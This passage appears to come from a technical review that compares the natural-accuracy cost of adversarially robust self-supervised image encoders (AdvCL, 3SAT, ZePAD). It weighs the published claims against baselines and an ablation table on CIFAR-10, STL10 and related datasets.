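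AdvCL improves on RoCL in both natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, but adversarial pretraining still lowers its natural accuracy. At 80.9%, its natural accuracy is about 10 points below SimCLR's in Kim and colleagues' tests. The 2021 paper that introduced AdvCL reports better robustness without any loss of accuracy, and the main problem with that claim is the supervised baseline. With a standard probe, AdvCL beats that paper's supervised adversarial training by 1.1 points in natural accuracy and 0.4 under AutoAttack. Luo and colleagues used a better-tuned supervised baseline, which beats the same AdvCL results by 3.5 and 3.7 points.

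Fang and colleagues write that 3SAT loses almost none of the quality of ordinary self-supervised features. With a standard probe, 3SAT has 89.1% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10. They built it on the BYOL training script from solo-learn, a library of self-supervised methods. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* reports 94.4% for solo-learn's BYOL encoder, but with a three-layer classifier, which may explain part of the difference. Even if adversarial training caused the whole 5.3-point gap, the loss would be small and the trade-off much better than RoCL's. If BYOL also scored zero under AutoAttack, 3SAT would have higher overall accuracy than BYOL once attackers altered more than about 10% of inputs.

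The strongest claim is "zero sacrifice", made for ZePAD, the 2026 defence that combines two adversarially fine-tuned public encoders with a third encoder trained on clean local data. In tests where the attacker knew both public encoders but not the local one, average natural accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and by about half a point on STL10 and ImageNet20. It rose by 5 to 21 points on the other three datasets.

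The large gains are weak evidence of how robustness affects natural accuracy, because the baseline has no encoder trained on the new dataset. The comparison with other defences also uses a weak baseline, where ordinary adversarial training reached only 22.2% natural accuracy on STL10. Luo and colleagues' supervised version reached 49.4% without a pretrained encoder.

One ablation on animal photographs offers a fairer baseline, because it keeps all three encoders and removes only the adversarial fine-tuning.

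| System | Natural | Under AdvEncoder attack |
|---|---|---|
| One public encoder, no defence | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| Three encoders, no adversarial fine-tuning | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Two fine-tuned public encoders, no local encoder | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.7% | 74.7% |

In this test, adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by 15.3 points and natural accuracy by 0.8, which is consistent with the title's claim of no loss in natural accuracy. Without the local encoder, natural accuracy was 7.2 points lower, which suggests that the clean encoder compensates for what the fine-tuned ones lose. The ablation covers only one public encoder and one dataset, and AdvEncoder is a weaker test than an attack on the whole system. ZePAD also takes about 32% longer per batch than a single encoder and uses more than twice the memory.
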